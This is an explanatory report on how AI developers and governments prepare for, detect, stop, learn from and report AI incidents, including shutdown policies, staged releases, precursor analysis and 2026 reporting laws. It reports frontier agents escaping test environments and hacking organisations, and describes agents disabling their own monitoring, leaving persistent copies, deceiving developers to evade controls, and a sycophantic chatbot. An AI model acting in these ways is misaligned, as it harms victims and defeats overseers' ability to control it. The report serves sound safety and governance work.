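In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. On 16 October the US government published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, which writes technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects the most sensitive government networks; and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general.

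The agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages. To prepare, developers build technical controls and get their staff ready. To detect trouble, they watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitors work. They respond by collecting evidence and shutting the activity down, and recover by confirming that containment holds before work resumes. Finally, they report to the people affected, the government and the public.

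The agencies address control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

Practice 2, on readiness, covers severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, and partnerships with independent auditors. Practice 6 covers mitigation and shutdown. According to Johnson, the agencies want developers to have "shut down policies" that specify when a model or a test should go offline.

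Japan's AI Safety Institute had taken up the subject nine months earlier in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". AI systems change their behaviour in use and depend on outside data and services, so nobody can find every risk beforehand. The institute therefore advises organisations to put more effort into detecting failures and limiting the damage. It judges their readiness by observability, meaning how well staff can see what a system is doing and why, and controllability, meaning how precisely they can contain it.

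An organisation that can stop its AI agents but can't observe them well tends to stop too many. Suppose an insurer runs forty agents and one starts approving claims it should refuse. Staff can switch off that agent alone if they can identify it from the records. Otherwise they have to switch off all forty, and the memory of that disruption will make the next manager slower to stop anything.

The two governments start from fairly similar premises, since the American agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weak points frequently. They differ more on using AI to respond to incidents. The Japanese institute explores an AI that would judge what caused an incident and how far it reaches, while the Americans warn against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers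 had come to do almost exactly that, because their systems produce too much data for people to read. AI monitors may therefore be unavoidable, but a switch that a person can use without going through any AI is comparatively easy to add.

### Stop authority and triggers

Whoever is on duty needs the passwords to cut off a model without anyone's help, a deputy for nights and holidays, and a manager who is not responsible for meeting the release date. Their wages are a small part of the cost. Stopping a large training run leaves expensive chips idle. However, developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they lose only the work since the last copy.

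Suppose that a needless stop costs $240,000, and that a real failure, which a stop would have prevented, costs $50 million. Stopping then pays whenever the chance of a real failure is above

240,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.48%.

A duty officer who stops right at that threshold will be wrong more than 99 times in 100. A company that judges its officers by their false alarms will therefore get far too few stops, even if every officer is competent and honest.

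The American agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been told the risks. That suits restarting, when there is time to think, but it could do harm when a project needs to stop quickly if junior staff take it as a reason to wait for an executive's approval. High-reliability organisations let anyone halt the work, and an AI company can do the same while leaving the decision to restart to its executives.

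An auditor can test whether the authority to order a stop is real by asking for the record of past stops, including who ordered each one, how the company treated that person afterwards and how long the stop took. Two busy years without a stop would suggest that nobody feels free to order one.

Triggers set in advance save the duty officer from some of the arguments about whether to stop a system. A developer might decide, before training begins, that if an agent contacts any internet address outside its approved list, software will end the run at once and a person will review the logs before anyone resumes it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy of this kind, with automatically enforced responses for each scenario. They also want companies to score the severity of incidents, but they leave work on severity scores for the future, so for now each company can rate its own incidents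 on its own scale.

Triggers require little effort beyond weeks of internal argument and dealing with false alarms. They often fail because they are vague, since a manager can interpret "serious concern" however suits them on the day. A company can also quietly raise a limit as a model gets close to it. To guard against that, the company could give an outside auditor a dated copy of the triggers before training starts. The auditor could later compare it with the logs to check whether each crossing led to the promised action. Even clear triggers that nobody has quietly changed cover only what somebody predicted, so the duty officer must also be free to stop a model for a reason not on the list.

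### Staged release and the way back

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and a new version has a fault that appears in one of every 100,000. If 1% of users get it first, it will have 100,000 conversations a day. The chance that a fault with probability p appears at least once in n conversations is

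1 − (1 − p)^n,

which comes to 63% after one day and 95% after three. Three days' delay therefore buys a good chance that a rare fault shows itself while only 1% of users are exposed.

Somebody still has to notice a failure during a staged release. Harm that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, will not show in a three-day stage, however many users it includes. An outsider can check the release logs to see what share of users each stage reached and how long it lasted. It is a good sign if the logs show that some releases were rolled back.

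Companies are most tempted to skip the stages for updates that look small. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without staging it, because the company treated updates of that type as routine. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

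Rolling back can also make a failure worse. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held obsolete code, which began flooding the stock market with orders. Staff removed the new software from the other seven, which triggered the same obsolete code there. Apparently nobody had tested the rollback under those conditions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

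To be able to roll back, an AI company needs to keep the old model, enough chips to run it, and surrounding software that still works with it. Restoring the old model does not undo emails an agent has sent or payments it has made. The agent may also have left a scheduled task or a copy of itself on another machine, which the rollback would not remove. The American agencies therefore tell developers to map and restrict the places where an agent could leave these behind, and to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so that staff can discard the whole environment.

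Deciding what to cut off takes preparation too. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw up a decision tree before an incident, showing what they can isolate without breaking the service and the harm that doing nothing would cause. An auditor can then pick a day, ask the company to restore the previous version, and time how long it takes.

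### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could return to an earlier version. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, more fully, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

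By Sunday, staff were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT was back on the old version roughly four days after the release was complete.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, users in a small trial liked it, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns, which OpenAI later admitted was a mistake.

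The small trial was a kind of staged release, but it failed because it measured, in effect, whether users liked the model. OpenAI concluded that a new signal it had added to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. People often like flattery, so a longer trial of the same kind might only have strengthened the case for launching.

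OpenAI reversed the update quickly once someone gave the order. Before the launch, however, testers could raise concerns but not stop the release, and no rule required a delay when they raised one. The rollback also could not undo any decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's August 2025 technical report on GPT-5 did include a sycophancy test, on which the new model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether testers can now block a launch, because a blocked launch may leave no public trace.

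Removing GPT-4o proved harder than undoing one update to it. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out, but users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people use it and the more attached they become to it, so a withdrawal plan made at launch can be out of date a year later.

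The October 2026 practices would not clearly apply to a case like this, because a flattering chatbot does not breach its operator's limits as an escaped agent does. However, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, lists sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm among the malfunctions that count as AI incidents. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. The areas for future work in NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), include new resources to help model developers prepare.

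### Slack

Slack is capacity that a company keeps free, such as engineers without a full schedule or chips that no project depends on. In systems with little slack, people may struggle to understand an error, let alone respond to it, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, drawing on Perrow's work on normal accidents.

Jackson, writing for the research organisation RAND, thinks slack and other forms of resilience can pay for themselves. He argues that long-run success depends on how much of AI's benefit is left after losses from accidents, so a firm or country that gets advanced AI later but handles its failures better could overtake the leader. Companies seem to have a lot of room to improve. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five of those already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

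The argument is weaker for a developer that does not pay for its own accidents. If its agent wrecks a stranger's network, the stranger bears most of the cost unless a court or regulator shifts it. Jackson deliberately leaves aside most questions about who gains and who loses. Developers will probably build in too little slack if competitive advantage is their only reason to do so.

Spare chips can run low-priority experiments that staff are free to drop within minutes, which makes the reserve much cheaper than leaving the chips idle. But somebody's deadline comes to depend on those experiments, and after a few months the chips are no longer available in an emergency, even though the budget still lists them as a reserve. An auditor can check for this by asking which jobs the company would drop in an emergency and when it last dropped them.

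Companies that use an outside provider's AI also need a reserve. One item on a readiness checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, is whether a company could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to handle the evidence during an incident. A company that would first have to negotiate a contract has no such reserve.

A developer can also build slack into its schedule. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make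 AI more powerful.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the 42-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or at most about 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and rival developers have not stopped, which would help explain the small estimate.

This should discourage anyone who hoped the delay would give the world more time. But six weeks of slack inside one company could still be very valuable if engineers use it to close security holes they would otherwise have carried into the next model. The forecast does not measure that benefit, but Anthropic could let outsiders judge it by publishing what it meant to fix before January and how much of that it fixed.

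The 14-day wait works like a staged release inside the company, because it gives staff time to find problems in a model before it helps build its successor. Its value depends on whether anyone looks for problems during those days. An auditor could check the logs to see whether the research teams stayed off the model. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Because the pause depends on a condition, it can't expire with the work unfinished, as a pause with a fixed end date could, but somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough.

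### Contacts and drills

The first person to notice that an agent has escaped may work for the organisation it is attacking. That person needs a way to reach the developer, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up a channel for such reports. A staffed telephone line and mailbox cost little, though someone has to sort out false reports. The channel is useless if nobody monitors it at weekends, or if the person who does cannot reach the duty officer. Anyone can check the channel by sending a test report and timing the reply.

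A channel also helps victims only if they know whose agent is attacking them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Potential victims can do some of the preparation themselves, for example by using the SANS checklist to see whether their incident plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers.

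Drills show whether the other preparations work together. They can take little time. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Governments run larger drills. In the second exercise described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft plan for working together on AI security incidents.

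A tabletop exercise tests decisions but will not reveal practical faults such as a duty officer's expired password, so a developer also needs live drills in which someone actually cuts off a model that is doing harmless work. These drills interrupt the service and may annoy customers. Either kind of drill tests little when everyone knows the date and the script ends well. A harder version, also on the SANS list, simulates two or more severe incidents in the same week, which would show whether the spare staff exist. An outsider should ask what problems the last drill found and what the company changed, since a drill that found none was probably too easy.

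### Preparation outside the firm

Defences outside the model also have to be in place before a failure. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) divide them into avoiding harmful uses, defending against the harm when they happen anyway, and remedying its effects. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences.

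Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and attacks a group of hospitals. A law that makes developers liable for such attacks is a form of avoidance, because it gives them a reason to secure their tests. For defence, the hospitals patch their computers and prepare to lock out an intruder within minutes. The remedy includes compensation, and paper records that let surgeons keep operating while the computers are down. Hospitals, legislators and insurers can do all of this without controlling the model, and most of it would also help against human attackers.

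It takes time, however, and AI spreads quickly. Public help may also be shrinking. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued new advice in December to help government agencies and critical infrastructure defend against attacks that use AI. But the agency is also rolling back services that support critical infrastructure, according to *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026). A large bank can replace these services with its own staff, but a small water company may not be able to.

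Customers also have to prepare for the developer's safety measures. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world, so every organisation that depends on AI needs a plan for one. A hospital could practise by running one ward for a day without its AI tools. If customers can manage without the model for a day, a needless stop costs less, so the developer's duty officer can justify stopping on a weaker suspicion. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of a needless stop from $240,000 to $60,000 would lower the threshold for stopping from 0.48% to 0.12%.

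## Noticing near misses and estimating what they warn of

A duty officer can act on a suspicion only if someone has noticed something suspicious. For the worst failures, someone has to notice the warning signs beforehand, because nobody may be left to learn from the failure itself. Other dangerous industries learn about accidents they have not yet had by collecting near misses and estimating how close each one came to disaster. AI developers can use the same method, although one of the numbers it needs is much harder to estimate for an AI agent than for a nuclear reactor.

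### What counts as an incident or a near miss

An institution's definitions determine which events it records. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which an agent breaches its operator's limits or oversight without being instructed to. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the cause of a control incident. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the company. It can also qualify without any hacking, as when an agent makes a payment or moves a machine without permission. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

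Older definitions start from harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, covers harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system allegedly played a part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction has led to actual harm, such as an injury, a breach of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that other definitions also differ on whether to include near harms, and legal reporting duties mostly follow the narrower definitions, which require actual harm.

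Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist catches the mistake. This would count as a near harm in the database, but not as an incident under the OECD definition. If the agent was allowed to order drugs and got the dose wrong, the error probably isn't a control incident either. Now suppose an agent escapes its test environment, reads files on another of the company's servers and harms nobody. That is a control incident, but not an incident under the OECD definition. A developer that used only the OECD definition would have no record of either event.

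Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. If a faulty model gives 10,000 people the same bad advice, either answer is defensible, but a developer that switches between them can't compare its incident counts from year to year.

Published totals are therefore hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It describes these as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of serious cases. It also presents the growth as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety checks. That may be true, but the totals alone can't show it, since far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023 and more journalists were looking for failures.

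The totals also mix very different events. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's newest entries included reports that a medical transcription tool had added false drug use to a patient's record and that a police officer had used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. These are real harms, but a hundred more like them would be little help in estimating how likely an agent is to escape its operator's control.

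*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that public databases mostly capture highly visible events. It recommends getting data directly from the organisations that use AI, including logs of failures that somebody caught before they took effect. These logs make it possible to estimate what share of failures cause harm, which the public databases can't show. Three harms would suggest that the safeguards often fail if there were ten failures in total, but that they nearly always work if there were 10,000.

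### How events come to light

Developers rely heavily on automated flags. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, slower software that re-examines whatever the filters flag, and other programs that search the stored logs from time to time. People find problems that the software misses, such as when staff notice odd behaviour, users complain about bad answers, or outsiders discover that an agent has been in their systems.

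*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors also had a higher false alarm rate in the generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% in the others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

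Most of these incidents were slow responses or failed deployments rather than safety problems, and the records end before the long-running agents of 2026. But 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the model's output was wrong, and users often found those. Software can easily measure whether a model answered within two seconds, but it is harder to check automatically whether the answer was good. Misbehaviour by an agent probably resembles a bad answer more than a slow one.

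Near misses are harder to find than incidents because nobody complains about an attack that failed. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. As a result, events can go unnoticed for a long time. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's escaped-agent incident in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of the evidence had presumably existed before anyone searched for it.

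The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no logs to search. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone along the chain, including the businesses that build agents on such models. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

A company can estimate how many near misses it overlooks by staging harmless imitations. Suppose staff secretly plant 20 of them and their colleagues catch 12, or 60%. If the company also recorded 12 real near misses that year, the true number was probably closer to 20. It could be even higher, because an AI agent that conceals its actions is harder to catch than a staged imitation.

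### Precursor analysis

A precursor is an event that forms part of a known path to a larger accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has analysed precursors since 1979. A review committee had told it in 1978 to make more use of operating data, and the Three Mile Island accident then made the work urgent.

By law, nuclear plants must report failures of safety equipment and other significant events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor checks 100 to 200 of these reports a year against fixed criteria and screens out about 85%. Analysts then put most of the remaining events into a computer model of the plant concerned. The model starts from what actually happened and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. The analysts multiply the probabilities along each path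 that ends in damage to the reactor core, then add the results. The total is the chance that the event would have become a severe accident.

Sometimes equipment is broken but happens not to be needed, such as a backup generator that could not have started for three months. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over those months. An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress. The programme is independent of the staff who license reactors, so the people who approved a plant do not judge how close it came to core damage.

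In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically and its backup generators started. Hunter (2025) estimates in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that the chance of this leading to core damage was four in a million. The event was one of ten precursors that year. Analysts found nine of them among 165 reports, and an inspection found the tenth.

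Analysts can combine the results into an accident rate for a whole industry:

λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Here λ is the expected number of accidents a year, f is how many times a year a given type of precursor occurs, and p is the chance that such a precursor becomes an accident. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts the first use of the method on American reactors. Analysts read about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a severe accident about every four years on average. The 58 precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave a rate about one-fourteenth as high, partly because plants had added protective features.

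The arithmetic is the same for AI. Suppose a developer's agents get hold of a password they should not have 12 times a year, and each time there is a 1 in 200 chance that a serious break-in follows. The expected rate is

12 × 1/200 = 0.06 a year,

or one break-in about every 17 years. If the estimate of the chance is wrong by a factor of ten and the true figure is 1 in 20, the rate is 0.6 a year, or one break-in every 20 months.

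Suppose also that an agent switches off its own monitoring once every five years, and that half of such events would end in a serious break-in. This adds 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 expected serious break-ins a year, more than all the stolen passwords together. The risk from near misses at American reactors is similarly concentrated. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A developer that judges its safety by the number of near misses could halve that number and barely reduce the danger.

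### Why the chance is hard to estimate for AI

The NRC's method rests on decades of work on how reactors fail. Sattison says that such a programme needs risk models mature enough for analysts to be confident they have identified the possible accident sequences. It also needs nearly complete reporting, which the NRC gets because it has inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties. AI has neither mature risk models nor nearly complete reporting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the values of the most important numbers in them. They therefore disagree about which types of precursor belong in the formula's sum, as well as about each p. The estimate also omits any type that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is.

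Data on AI also go out of date quickly. A pump that failed once in 1,000 tests last year will probably fail about as often this year, but an AI developer may replace its model every few months, and the new model may get past barriers that stopped the old one.

Barriers against an AI agent are also less likely to fail independently. Suppose three barriers separate a test agent from the internet, each fails one time in ten, and the agent gets past one before the test ends. If the barriers fail independently, the agent had a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the other two. But an agent that can beat one barrier is probably better than average at beating barriers, and may look for the next one. If its chance at each remaining barrier was one in two, the near miss had a 1 in 4 chance of becoming an escape, even though the log would look the same.

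Developers can measure some of this by starting an agent in a sealed copy of the system, already past the first barrier, and counting how often it gets through the next. Where they cannot measure, they can check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If a break-in would cost $50 million, the passwords in the earlier example carry an expected loss of $3 million a year at the low estimate and $30 million at the high one. A $1 million repair that solves the problem is worth making at either estimate. The estimate matters more for an expensive remedy, such as cancelling a release.

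### What a clean record proves

A developer that has never had a catastrophe may think this shows that the risk is low. Suppose it has made ten independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of catastrophe, and all ten went well. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^10. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten clean trials leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the chance of failure per trial. The true chance may be far lower, but ten trials are too few to rule out one that high. The developer would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

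Even this assumes that past trials resemble the next one. A million safe conversations with a chatbot do not count as trials of an agent that can rent computers, and the count may have to restart near zero for a much more capable model.

Time without an accident is weak evidence for the same reason. If break-ins happen at random and average 0.06 a year, a developer has a 94% chance of having none in the first year. At 0.6 a year the chance is still 55%, so one year without a break-in hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. Ten such years would be strong evidence for the lower rate, because their probability is 55% at that rate and about 0.25% at the higher one, but developers are unlikely to run the same system for that long.

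### The anthropic shadow

The record of unsurvivable disasters may also be biased, because only survivors can examine it. Philosophers call this the anthropic shadow. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains it with asteroid impacts and a simple probability model.

Imagine 1,000 planets on which intelligent life could evolve. Asteroids hit half of them, and life recovers well enough to produce astronomers on only one in ten of those. Astronomers then exist on the 500 planets that escaped and on 50 that were hit. Only 50 of the 550 groups, or 9%, find an impact in their planet's past, although the true chance was 50%. Astronomers who trusted their own planet's record would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

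*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids this bias by deriving an upper limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters from evidence that does not depend on humanity's survival. The limit applies to natural dangers, so it offers no reassurance about newly invented technology.

Critics object that survival is still evidence of safety. If a prisoner is still alive after a firing squad shoots, he has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed the alternative. People who were alive before a dangerous experiment can likewise treat their survival as some evidence that it was safe. This objection seems strong for AI, since everyone who studies its record was already alive when most of it happened. The astronomers are in a different position, because they exist only if the impact spared their ancestors. For AI, the small number of relevant trials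 is probably a much bigger problem than the anthropic shadow. The shadow also hides near misses far less than catastrophes, because an event with a 1 in 200 chance of killing everyone leaves people alive to record it 199 times out of 200.

### Why near misses make people bolder

A record of near misses helps only if people treat them as warnings, but many people find them reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown University, tested this in two sets of experiments. In the first, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, and both ratings differed significantly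 from those after a failure.

The second set tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, described in the supplement by Dillon and Tinsley, all participants received the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Precursor analysis may therefore not be enough, because a manager may accept the calculated probability of failure and still feel that nothing will go wrong.

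Some reassurance is rational, since a harmless outcome is slightly more likely if the risk is low. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not fully explain their results.

Later studies used more familiar dangers. In one, described in ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), about 100 people, many of them business students, decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new house in a hurricane area. One group knew of no near misses, another knew of one the year before, and a third of near misses in each of the past three seasons. The researchers concluded that people mistake good luck for resilience.

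These were hypothetical choices, and a safety engineer might do better at work, but airlines show a similar weakness. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger. NASA managers made much the same mistake before both space shuttle accidents.

How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) reports work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin in which people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more inclined to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report that begins "no customer data was lost" therefore encourages the first, riskier interpretation, even if the statement is true.

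### Asking what stopped it

For each near miss, someone should find out what kept it from becoming an accident and whether that was luck. In *Safety II White Paper*, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this for American aviation, in which reports would record which barriers failed, which held, and what people did to prevent an accident. They applied the method to four incidents in which aircraft came into conflict on or near a runway, and found that each time some barriers had failed but others had held. At Austin airport in February 2023, the crew of an arriving aircraft acted quickly and averted a possible catastrophe. The method is promising but new, and they concede that few practical uses of Safety-II have yet produced immediate benefits.

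Two near misses can look identical in a log even though different things prevented the harm. Suppose a test agent copies a password from a shared folder and tries to log in to the company's main cloud account. The login might fail because engineers have blocked all logins from test machines, or because the password happened to expire the night before. The block will probably work again tomorrow, although somebody should still find out why the password was in the folder. If the agent failed only because the password had expired, the company was lucky and should investigate as thoroughly as if the agent had got in.

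Skilled human intervention can also depend on luck. If an engineer stopped the agent because she stayed late and happened to look at the right screen, the company should ask who would have noticed on another night.

Reviewers judge decisions more fairly if they don't know the outcome. A company can remove the outcome from the file, ask reviewers to rate the decisions and estimate the range of possible results, and only then tell them what happened. This counters people's tendency, found by Dillon and Tinsley, to rate a lucky manager as highly as a successful one. Managers can also encourage closer scrutiny by reminding people of their accountability and the project's importance. In experiments with business students and NASA staff, short messages about both made people examine near misses more critically.

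A company that does all this will probably record more near misses, and its board may take the increase as bad news. The staged events can help explain the increase. If staff caught 60% of the staged events both last year and this year while the number of real near misses recorded doubled, the agents or their tasks have probably become more dangerous. If the catch rate instead rose from 30% to 60%, the company has probably just become better at noticing near misses.

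## Reporting failures: who must tell whom, how soon, and with what protection

A company can use records of its near misses to make itself safer, but other developers and the people its agents might harm benefit only if the company tells them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Most of the arguments in 2026 were about formal reporting, because governments had to decide which events count, how fast a company must report them, and what the authority may do with the information.

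### The duties at the end of 2026

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test. State laws and the EU's AI Act require some reporting, and federal agencies have also requested it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No |
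| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Only through the deception clause |
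| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State regulator | As in California |
| White House task force (request, October 2026) | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | A federal process, still in design that month | Unclear |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, practices 8 to 10 (voluntary, October 2026) | Control incidents | None that binds | The people affected, the three agencies and the public | Yes |

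Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts, to August 2028. Companies have almost nothing to report under Article 73 until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

The postponement did not affect Article 55. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, and companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepted fixed reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is still unclear whether a company must report an agent that breaks into a stranger's network but injures nobody. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes such an event. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity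 breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, most incidents must be reported only if they have caused harm. Stolen weights and loss of control qualify only if someone is killed or injured. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must be reported even if no one is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

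The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition. It also covered a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would probably have included some of the escapes of summer 2026. The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the definition close to California's. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and 2027 start.

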